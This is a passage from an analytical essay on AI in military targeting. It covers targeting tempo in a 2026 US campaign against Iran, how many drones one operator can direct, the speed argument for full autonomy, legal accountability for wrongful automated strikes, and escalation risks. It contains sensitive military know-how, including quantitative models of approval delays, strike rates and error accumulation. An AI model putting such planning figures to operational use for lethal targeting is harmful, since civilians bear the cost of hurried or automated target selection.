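Most of the 72 hours go to staff work. Commanders' guidance takes 12, developing and ranking the targets takes 24, and matching them with weapons and aircraft takes 30, partly at the same time as work on the target list. Writing the detailed orders takes another six. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software like that used by parcel companies could cut the time needed to schedule aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. It could also keep everyone on the same target list. Planners now work from separate spreadsheets and slides, so someone with an old copy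 may attack a site that has since moved to the no-strike list. Automating this work would save far more time than removing the approval, and could prevent some mistakes.

The delay may be longer than the five minutes, because a busy commander can take hours to answer a request. An army can shorten that wait by authorizing more officers to approve strikes.

Targets that move fall between the missile and the depot in how much time they leave for a decision. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher stays in one place for ten minutes, and the strike takes seven minutes without approval. A five-minute approval makes the strike two minutes late, while a two-minute approval leaves a minute to spare. Speed matters a great deal here, but the army can strike fast enough with a person still deciding.

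Speeding up one step can also leave a force waiting for another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units that find and attack targets faster will run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They also expect that commanders who see software working quickly will give people less time for judgments that the software does not make easier.

### A thousand targets in a day

The largest recent test of tempo was Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. At a briefing two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, later said that AI had cut work that used to take hours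 or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) adds that US forces had reportedly used Maven and Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

At a thousand targets in 24 hours, one officer approving all of them without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers on duty at any time would have more than 14 minutes per target. The headline figure is therefore compatible with human approval, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

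The first day's strikes also do not show how fast people and software can find new targets. Caine said that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against these targets. Planners could have chosen many of them long before the war, so the first day's strikes mainly show how many prepared strikes the force could carry out at once.

Later totals give a better idea of the sustained pace. Cooper reported nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, according to Israel National News. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000, and its successor, *The First 29 Days* (2026), gives more than 11,000. The daily rates below are calculated from these totals.

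| Period | Targets struck | Approximate rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Up to about 100 hours | Almost 1,000 more | 300 |
| Rest of the first 13 days | About 4,000 more | 450 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 more | 310 |

After the first day, the rate fell to between a third and a half of that day's level. The totals are rounded official claims that combine planned and new targets, so the differences between the later periods may mean little. The second fact sheet reports more than 11,000 combat flights, or roughly one for every target. If each strike needed about one flight, approving targets faster would not have increased the number struck unless there were also more flights.

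How much of this tempo came from AI is unknown. Homeland Security News Wire credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve the first day's total, but does not estimate their share. Cooper did not specify which processes took "seconds", and he had an interest in presenting the campaign as a success. Nobody has published a comparison with what the same aircraft, munitions and plans would have achieved without the software.

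Twenty people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an earlier targeting cell of more than two thousand. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), based on interviews and a visit to one of the unit's exercises, reports that they did this in training, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. No enemy was jamming them or setting out decoys. Because they matched the earlier cell rather than outperforming it, the hundredfold gain was in targets per member of staff. The army could use that gain to handle more targets, or to handle the same number with fewer people.

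Probasco reports that Army leaders aim to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack. If a cell of twenty people made all of them and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, and hurried reviewers catch few errors. Even if the cell dismissed nine targets in ten, it would approve 2,400 a day, more than twice as many as the United States struck on the first day in Iran. The force would probably have too few aircraft or munitions to strike them all.

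### How many vehicles one person can direct

Researchers who study human control of robots use a measure called fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can direct. A simple estimate is:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can go unattended + attention it needs each time) / attention it needs each time

An FPV drone that a pilot steers by hand can't go unattended, so its fan-out, the number of drones one person can direct, is one. If each drone flies itself for four and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can direct ten.

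That figure assumes that the drones find targets one at a time. If all ten find a possible target at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits four and a half minutes before the operator looks at its target. A truck may have left by then, though a radar station will probably still be there. Demands on operators arrived unevenly aboard the USS Carney. Stancy reports 51 engagements in six months, about two a week, but in one of them the ship shot down 14 drones.

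One commander directed about 100 ground and air robots in exercises at US Army urban training sites under OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The commander completed the missions, but researchers estimated that the workload often crossed the threshold for overload. The commander gave groups of robots tasks such as surrounding a building, which takes much less attention than judging 100 possible targets. The same distinction applies to the Chinese soldier said to control more than 200 drones. Automated flight lets a person leave a vehicle unattended for longer, but deciding whether a truck is military still takes that person just as long.

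Air forces are now testing the idea with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Hindustan Times reports that on 17 June 2026 the US Air Force ordered both competing designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, into production. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. By late September, it had received its first two at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to experiment with how to use them with crewed jets.

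The Air Force describes these two aircraft as semi-autonomous. The F-22 pilot's October flight involved only one uncrewed jet, a YFQ-44A, so it does not show how many a pilot could direct in combat. China has developed a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and one proposed job for the second crew member is to manage drones. This would lighten the pilot's workload, but it also implies that directing drones can be a full-time job.

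The limit may also change after delivery, because the Air Force buys the flying software separately from the aircraft. The YFQ-44A has switched from one company's software to another's mid-flight. An update could let a jet go unattended for longer, or let it choose targets, without any visible change to the aircraft.

### The argument from competitive speed

Some military planners expect competition to eventually force every military to use weapons that attack without waiting for a person. They argue that a force that waits will lose to an enemy that doesn't. Klare quotes a 2018 US Congressional Research Service report that considered it "possible if not likely" that enemy systems would make a human role impractical and that the US military would feel compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons. Armed forces could feel compelled to do this even if the planners' argument were wrong.

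A simple duel shows when it is right. Two equally armed sides search for each other, and whoever strikes first wins. One side attacks as soon as it finds the other, while the other side takes 10 seconds longer because a person decides. If each side's chance of finding the other stays constant from one second to the next, the human-controlled side strikes first with probability:

*s* × e^(−*d*/*m*)

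Here *d* is the 10-second delay, *m* is the automated side's average search time, and *s* is the human-controlled side's share of the two sides' combined search rate, which is one half if both search equally well.

| Automated side's average search time | Human-controlled side's search rate | Chance that the human-controlled side strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Equal | 49% |
| 10 minutes | 20% higher | 54% |
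| 10 seconds | Equal | 18% |
| 10 seconds | Twice as high | 25% |

When finding the enemy takes minutes, the time needed for a human decision makes almost no difference, and slightly better sensors more than make up for it. When finding the enemy takes seconds, the human-controlled side usually loses, even with sensors that are twice as good. The speed argument for full automation therefore holds for a ship's last line of defence and for close encounters between drones, but not for war as a whole.

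The duel also leaves out mistakes. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, a careful review raised precision from 49% to 81%. If each munition destroys what it is aimed at, reviewing targets lets a force destroy about 65% more military vehicles with the same number of munitions. A force that is short of munitions may therefore gain more from the review than it loses in time. The review offers no such advantage over the assembly area, where almost every flag is correct. Speed can also lead a force to kill people on its own side, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003.

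Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a military that reduces the number of people in its decision process may cope less well when the software fails. An enemy who knows this has more reason to attack the software or corrupt its data, because fewer trained people remain to take over.

The argument is stronger when it concerns the number of vessels to control rather than the seconds available to decide. Klare reports that naval analysts think the US Navy might be able to buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one modern destroyer. If each needed its own crew of remote operators, the force would soon run out of trained people, and an opponent without that limit could put more vessels to sea. Automated navigation removes much of the limit while people still choose the targets. But when many vessels find targets at the same moment, the decisions still have to wait for the people available,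 as they did for the ship facing ten missiles.

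## Who answers for a wrongful attack

A force that saves time by removing the human decision also removes a person whom investigators could question after a mistake. In a hypothetical case on the road that carries 1,000 vehicles, a drone destroys a lorry full of flour and kills the driver, although nobody intended to kill a civilian. The enemy army uses the same make of lorry, and the recognition software labelled this one military with a score of 0.83.

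### The lorry in both arrangements

In the human-controlled version, a major orders attacks on military vehicles using the road that morning. A lieutenant pilots the drone, looks at the labelled lorry on her screen for 12 seconds and strikes. In the fully automated version, the major chooses a six-kilometre stretch of road, a 40-minute period, a target profile for military lorries and a score threshold. He launches a drone with no control link, and 25 minutes later it dives at the lorry.

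| Step | Human-controlled: who decides | Record | Fully automated: who or what decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The major approves attacks on military vehicles | His order | The major approves the area, period, profile and threshold | The mission file, if the unit keeps a copy |
| Classify | Software labels the lorry, and the lieutenant sees the label | Video at her station | Software labels the lorry, and nobody sees the label | Data on the drone, if its software saves any |
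| Choose the target | The lieutenant, who takes the lorry for a military one | Her command, its time, and her own account | Software, by a match with the profile | Data on the drone, if its software saves any |
| Strike | The lieutenant, who can turn away while the link lasts | Video until impact or loss of the link | Software | Wreckage |
| Assess | The lieutenant, from the last frames or a second drone | Later footage | Possibly nobody, until the driver's family complains | Whatever people on the ground collect |

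The lieutenant has seen this lorry, but she may have no idea how often the software mislabels lorries like it. In the automated version, the major has never seen the lorry, but he can find out the software's tested error rates and how much civilian traffic the road carries.

### Crimes and the mental element

*Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) lists the main legal routes to accountability after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon: international criminal law, state responsibility, product liability and corporate criminal liability. Armies can also discipline their own members.

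A crime consists of an act and a mental state. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a civilian's death, the person must have wanted it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The lieutenant believed she was attacking a military lorry, so she committed no war crime. The major also committed no war crime if he expected the drone to find military lorries.

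Either officer would be guilty of a deliberate attack on civilians, for example if she had fired at a driver she recognised as a civilian or he had set the profile to match civilian lorries. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues for a ban on fully automated weapons, accepts that someone who deploys one to kill civilians is directly responsible. Under both arrangements, therefore, an officer can be prosecuted for a deliberate killing but not for an honest mistake.

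The arrangements differ more when an officer knows the risk and goes ahead. On this road, slightly more than half of the software's flags were false at the looser threshold. If the major launches ten drones, and each hits the first vehicle it matches, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is about 99.9%. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read the Rome Statute as requiring near-certainty, and a major who knows these figures is nearly certain that at least one drone will hit a civilian vehicle. He could reply that he never aimed at civilians, and that each launch was a separate attack with roughly even odds. This reply has some legal force because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, criminal law ties intent to a specific attack.

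At the stricter threshold, the same ten launches carry a risk of about 73%, which is far too high but well short of near-certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and by that standard the major might be guilty after even a single launch.

### When a commander answers for a subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control, if they knew or should have known about them. It would apply to the major if the lieutenant made a habit of killing civilian drivers and he ignored the reports. It would not apply after her honest mistake, because she committed no crime.

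Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to holding a commander responsible for a wrongful attack by a fully automated weapon. First, a machine has no intent, so it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. Second, the commander may not know that a wrongful strike is coming. Third, nobody can punish a machine, and the commander may be unable to prevent the strike if the link to the weapon has failed or the weapon acts too fast. Fourth, the commander may lack effective control for the same reasons.

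These objections treat the weapon as a subordinate soldier, and that analogy is the weakest part of the case. A drone that compares images with a profile is equipment, and the law already holds people directly responsible for how they use equipment. Human Rights Watch replies that treating the weapon as equipment makes no difference, because the user is unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths. That depends on the facts, and on this road the major could have calculated the odds of civilian deaths beforehand.

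Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's mistake puts a commander on notice about every robot with the same programming. It should, more than one soldier's poor judgement puts him on notice about other soldiers, because copies of the same software will mislabel the same lorry in the same conditions. A major who launches again on this road after the first death, with the same profile and threshold, has a much weaker excuse. But this depends on his learning what the first drone hit, and in the automated arrangement there may be nobody to tell him.

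### Military discipline

Discipline does not require proof of intent. US military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the people who authorise or operate them to use appropriate care. A superior could reprimand the lieutenant for skipping a required check for civilian markings, or the major for launching without reading the traffic report.

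This is the most promising route against a careless officer in either arrangement, but it requires a duty specific enough that a breach can be shown. If no order states which false-alarm rate is acceptable or how recent a traffic count must be, the major can answer that he did what every other major does. Procedures for approving a target are older and more detailed than those for choosing a threshold, so the lieutenant is easier to hold responsible than the major. The army also judges its own members, so it can reprimand one officer and leave alone the staff who wrote a bad procedure.

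### Claims against the state and the maker

Under international humanitarian law, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do in a conflict, and a claimant does not have to show which of them was personally at fault. Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon. Whether the drone was human-controlled or fully automated makes little difference to the state's responsibility, because a soldier launched it in either case.

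Getting compensation from the responsible state is harder. The driver's family usually cannot sue a foreign state for harm done in combat, so their government has to bring the claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

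Suing the maker is harder still, at least in the United States. According to Human Rights Watch, US military contractors are immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it, and they are also immune from civil claims over wartime acts. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies behind the Aegis combat system on the Vincennes, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*. A human crew had decided to fire, but that did not help the families' claim against the manufacturers.

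Even if the maker had no immunity, the flour driver's family would struggle to prove a defect. The maker promised a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the mistake about this lorry was within that rate. The family could argue that the design itself was unsafe, but Human Rights Watch points out that they would have no comparable weapons to measure it against. They would have a better chance if the maker had hidden poor test results from the army, because a contractor that deliberately misleads the government loses its immunity.

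A no-fault scheme would pay the family on proof of harm alone. Human Rights Watch, in *Making the Case* (2016), doubts that many governments would adopt one and objects that compensation assigns no blame and punishes nobody. Both points are fair, but such a scheme would give the family money without a trial, which none of the other routes reliably does.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Even if nobody can be held legally responsible, someone may still deserve the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody deserves it. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. For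 example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning during use changes the rules it acts on, so its manual no longer describes how it behaves. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, so holding either of them responsible would be unjust. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in which no one can justly be held responsible for what they do.

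This argument applies poorly to the flour lorry, because the drone's software learned nothing in flight and the army knew its error rate before the launch. Matthias himself discusses a closer parallel, a program that looks for cancer cells under a microscope. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and he does not blame the programmer for a wrong diagnosis if everyone clearly knew the program's limits beforehand. Knowing the drone's limits makes the major more to blame, because he still launched it over a road full of civilians. The argument is stronger against a weapon that updates itself in the field. It also has some force when an army uses ordinary recognition software in scenes unlike any in its tests, because nobody knows the error rate there.

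*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to the ethics of war. Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He argues that the designers cannot fairly be held responsible for the attack because an autonomous system will do things they did not choose. The commanding officer cannot fairly be held responsible because he did not control the decision, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

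The premise could mean that somebody must deserve blame for each wrongful death. But nobody deserves blame for a careful soldier's honest mistake, so on this reading no army could fight justly. The premise could also mean that somebody must explain the death, make amends and change the procedure, which a commander can do for a drone's mistake too. Sparrow's robot is also far more capable than existing weapons, since it acts for reasons. *Warfare* describes today's autonomous weapons as tools that people wield, and sees no need yet to ask about a machine's own guilt.

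Human Rights Watch's version of the argument depends less on philosophy. The group argues that punishment should deter future crimes and show victims that the wrong done to them matters. If commanders expect to escape punishment by blaming the software, they have less reason to be careful with it. The objections to Matthias and Sparrow don't answer this worry, because it applies even when a commander deserves blame, as long as no court can convict him.

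Some weapons with automated parts do not raise the problem. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) illustrates its thesis with Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. Bullfrog automatically detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them. But a person may still choose the target, as with the self-aiming rifle, and the ordinary rules then apply to that person.

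### The launch as the responsible act

The simplest reply to the gap argument is that whoever launches the weapon accepts the risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of technologies, including artillery and strategic bombing, that put distance between the people who use force and the people it harms, and argues that AI accelerates this trend without fundamentally changing who is morally responsible. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, adds a condition: people keep both control and responsibility when they use a system to extend their will.

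Civil law offers some support for holding the person who deployed an AI system responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that in negligence cases a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it came about. The system's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the person who deployed it. By this reasoning, a major who knows that the software sometimes mistakes civilian lorries for military ones cannot defend himself by saying he did not expect this particular mistake.

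Under this reply, the major is answerable for carelessness, but seldom for a war crime. The reply also gives little basis for holding him responsible if he was careful. *Warfare* accepts that it may be unfair to blame the person who activated a machine for its unexpected action. Suppose reliable reports said that police had closed the road to civilians, but the flour lorry slipped past the barrier. Nobody would deserve blame, though the same would be true if the major had shelled the road with artillery.

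Commanders may not feel responsible, however. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of what their machines do. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an advance control directive, which could counteract this. It is modelled on the medical directive in which patients record, while they can still decide, which treatments they would accept later. Before the launch, a commander would record what the weapon may do and under which conditions. A commander who has to write down the false-alarm rate and the date of the last traffic count can't easily claim afterwards that he never considered them.

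A more drastic proposal is for a senior official to accept responsibility in advance for anything the weapon does, whether or not that official had a part in it. The driver's family would then know whom to blame. But punishing someone who could not have reduced the risk is unfair and deters nobody.

### Responsibility shared among many people

Several people contributed to the driver's death in both versions. Engineers chose the training images, someone set the threshold, the army approved the software, and the major decided where to use it. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco argues that human control is a series of judgments by designers, commanders and operators, rather than a single act such as pulling a trigger. She makes this argument in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises her three articles for the journal *International Law Studies*.

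Designers control a weapon through its training data, its testing and the operator's display. Commanders limit where and when it can be used and what types of target it can attack, and Trabucco thinks these limits can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary. But fatigue, automation bias and displays that hide uncertainty reduce what they can do, so in some ways they have the least control of the three groups.

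Her account undermines the claim that a fully automated attack involves no human judgment, because the major's choice of road was a consequential judgment. But her account does not settle how much blame each person deserves, and sharing responsibility makes it easier to evade. Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame each other, and a programming team may have many members. If 30 people each made a defensible choice, a prosecutor may find nobody whose conduct was bad enough to charge.

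Miller, who writes about collective and institutional responsibility, argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) that weapons with the human out of the loop should be prohibited. He thinks some weapons with a human on the loop may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. So a philosopher can believe that groups share responsibility and still want a person able to intervene. An army that relies on shared responsibility could at least name in advance who answers for each part: one person for the test results, another for the threshold, and a commander for where and when the weapon is used.

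### The moral crumple zone

Human control can produce the opposite injustice, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure that others built into the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

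A fatal road accident shows how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on its human operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people who expected her to stay alert for hours in a car that almost never needed her to intervene.

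The lieutenant is in a similar position. Her name and the time of her command are in the record, so investigators will find her first. They may learn only later that the army set a loose threshold because a human would check each flag, that it gave her 39 flags that morning, and that her screen showed the word "military" but not the score of 0.83. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would be just as easy to blame.

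The risk increases as each person supervises more weapons. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post argues that a soldier who supervises five drones and approves each strike is clearly in control, but that the role becomes more symbolic than real with 50 or 100. An army could then meet a requirement for human approval by employing someone whose main function is to take the blame. The lieutenant deserves blame only if she had the time, information and authority to refuse, and failed to use them.

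### The Kunduz hospital strike

People made every decision in the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, so it is a test of whether human control ensures accountability in practice. In the early hours of 3 October, an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The hospital belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had given US forces the hospital's coordinates.

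That November, General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the sequence of errors. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a proper briefing, and the aircraft's data link then failed. When they entered the coordinates of their intended target, a government building that the Taliban had seized, the aircraft's system pointed to an open field. The crew looked nearby for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. After the aircraft returned to its original course, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

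US Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from suspension from command to letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, the head of the command, said that "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts, and that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. The United States paid condolence money of $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the harm and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

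At Kunduz, the mental element that would protect the major in the automated lorry case protected a human crew who picked the target by eye. This counts against the argument that full automation destroys an otherwise reliable system of criminal accountability. Kunduz is not an isolated case, since the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike of 2021.

Human control made the attack easier to explain. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and could ask the crew what they had believed and why they had ignored the correct coordinates. They could then identify failures at several levels, from the aircraft to headquarters, and discipline people at each. After a fully automated strike on the same hospital, they could have questioned the people who planned the mission, but nobody could have described deciding to fire. However, simple software that compared the coordinates with the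 no-strike list could have prevented the attack without taking any decision away from people.

### What logs and recovered software can prove

A good record can partly replace the missing witness. In the automated lorry case, investigators would want four things that can each prove something different: the mission file with the major's settings, the exact software version, the images the drone recorded, and the score and time of each match.

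The *mission file* shows which risks the major accepted. If it sets the looser threshold and includes a busy road, he can't claim the drone exceeded its instructions. The file does not show what happened in flight, and neither do the instructions recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

*Images and scores* from the flight show which object triggered the attack, but not why the lorry scored 0.83, because a neural network stores no list of reasons. As Matthias noted in 2004, people can learn what such a network contains only by observing its behaviour. Investigators can, however, run the images through the same software version again, hide the canvas cover or change the colour of the cab, and see whether the score falls below the threshold. They could also test whether the stricter threshold would have spared the driver, but they have no way to rerun the lieutenant's 12-second decision.

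With a human-controlled weapon, a log of the operator's screen proves what it displayed and how long she had to decide, but not what she believed, which a criminal court needs to know. Investigators therefore still depend partly on her and her colleagues to be honest. According to research that *Warfare* cites, up to 45% of US soldiers and 60% of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Because a machine has no comrades to protect, a fully automated attack could leave a more truthful record.

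A weapon's record of an attack can help establish who is responsible only if the record survives. An attack drone usually destroys its computer when it hits the target, and a drone without a link cannot send its data home first. Developers could add memory built to survive the impact, but this adds cost and weight, and an army may not want the enemy to recover its target profiles. Encryption would reduce that danger, but only the attacking army could then read the data.

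Access to evidence is a problem in both arrangements. Human Rights Watch notes that prosecutions of commanders usually depend on the state handing over internal military evidence. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI system to an identified legal person and linking it to a machine-readable record of its authority, which in military use would be the mission plan. This would make it harder for an army to lose track of who authorised the drone or to rewrite the settings afterwards, but the army could still withhold the record from a foreign court. The drone's logs also could not establish that the lorry was carrying flour.

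## How each arrangement raises or lowers the risk of escalation

After a wrongful attack, the government whose people died may decide within hours whether to strike back, possibly years before a court decides who is responsible. That government's response largely determines whether the mistake grows into a wider conflict. Automated sensing creates some escalation risks whether people or machines choose the targets. Letting machines choose adds other risks, but removing the crew from the vehicle, as remotely piloted drones also do, may reduce the risk.

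### False warning and exposed forces

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had probably registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket flames. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

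In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the early-warning system. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, so nobody can say how close war came. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and their own officer would have mistakenly reported an attack.

Oko controlled no weapons, and its alarm went to a person. So a military in which people choose every target can still go to war over a false warning. Petrov could catch the error because he had information from outside the satellite system.

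Horowitz sees new dangers if states use machine learning to detect launches sooner. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because no large collection of real ones exists, and hackers might deceive it. A state that trusted it might employ fewer watch officers, or keep officers who defer to it. He thinks overconfidence is most likely early on, when people overrate a new technology. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically, and that awareness of these risks could make governments more cautious.

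Sensing can also raise the risk of escalation when it works perfectly. Nuclear powers hide missile submarines and mobile launchers so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them all. Klare describes Sea Hunter, an uncrewed 40-metre vessel that the US Navy and DARPA christened in 2016. They designed it to search for submarines for months at a time and report the submarines' positions to remote operators. Klare asks whether a missile submarine captain chased by a group of such vessels might launch his missiles for fear of losing them to an American first strike. He could have that fear even if people controlled every weapon on the pursuing side, but he would have more to fear if the vessels could attack without a human order.

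A country's fear that its nuclear forces are vulnerable can raise the risk of escalation even if the fear is unjustified. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by the research organisation RAND warned that better analysis and more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes a scenario in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic region. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might mistake the campaign for an attack on its nuclear deterrent and use nuclear weapons while it still could. A large enough attack by human-controlled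 drones could cause the same alarm.

A state that fears its hidden forces could be found also has more reason to automate its response, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a first strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

### One unintended attack in many encounters

A small error rate becomes a large risk when armed systems meet often. Suppose automated weapons patrol a disputed strait, and each encounter with foreign forces carries a chance *p* of an unintended attack. Over *n* independent encounters:

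chance of at least one unintended attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table assumes that *p* is 0.001, or one error per thousand encounters, and that people then stop some of the errors.

| Encounters | No human check | People stop 10% of errors | People stop 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 59% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99% | 63% |

Over 1,000 encounters, a careful check cuts the risk from 63% to 18%, while a hurried one hardly changes it. Even with a careful check, a force that has 5,000 encounters faces a 63% risk.

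A very low error rate would be hard to prove. Without human checks, a weapon would need an error rate of about one in 19,500 encounters to keep the risk of at least one error over 1,000 encounters below 5%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 58,000 realistic trial encounters without an error.

An unintended attack need not lead to a wider conflict. If one in ten such attacks leads to retaliation, the chance of retaliation over 1,000 encounters is about 10% without checks and 2% with careful checks. The real proportion probably depends on how many people the attack kills and how tense relations already are.

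The formula also assumes that one error does not make another more likely. This assumption is more accurate for weapons controlled by different people than for a fleet running the same program, because every copy of the program has the same faults. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the software has a hidden fault, and that a faulty version attacks wrongly in one encounter out of ten. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one unintended attack in 1,000 encounters is about 1%, compared with 63% if errors were independent. If the fault exists, however, the fleet will make about 100 unintended attacks in those encounters unless someone intervenes.

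A hundred mistakes at once carry a much higher risk of escalation than a hundred spread over years. An opponent might believe that one attack was an accident, but dozens on the same morning look like a planned offensive. A clean record is also less reassuring, because even after thousands of encounters without a mistake, the conditions that trigger the fault may not have occurred yet.

People can share a fault too, such as when a whole unit receives the same mistaken warning. A commander can ground a fleet of faulty weapons after the first mistake, but only if word reaches the commander before the other weapons attack. In 2003, the Patriot system misclassified two allied jets less than two weeks apart.

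### Exchanges too fast to stop

Two automated forces could respond to each other's attacks before anyone understood what had started the exchange. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes such "flash wars" as a common worry. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for combat too fast for humans to control, and some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that at that speed people might lose control of escalation and find the war much harder to end.

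The size of such an exchange depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes on average (*r*). If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, including the first, which is 2 attacks when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the exchange may continue until one side runs out of weapons or somebody turns them off. Suppose *r* would be 1.2 with automatic responses, but people review each response and hold back half of them. This lowers *r* to 0.6, and the average exchange ends after 2.5 attacks. People can also escalate a conflict with *r* above 1, as they have in many wars, but usually slowly enough for leaders to negotiate.

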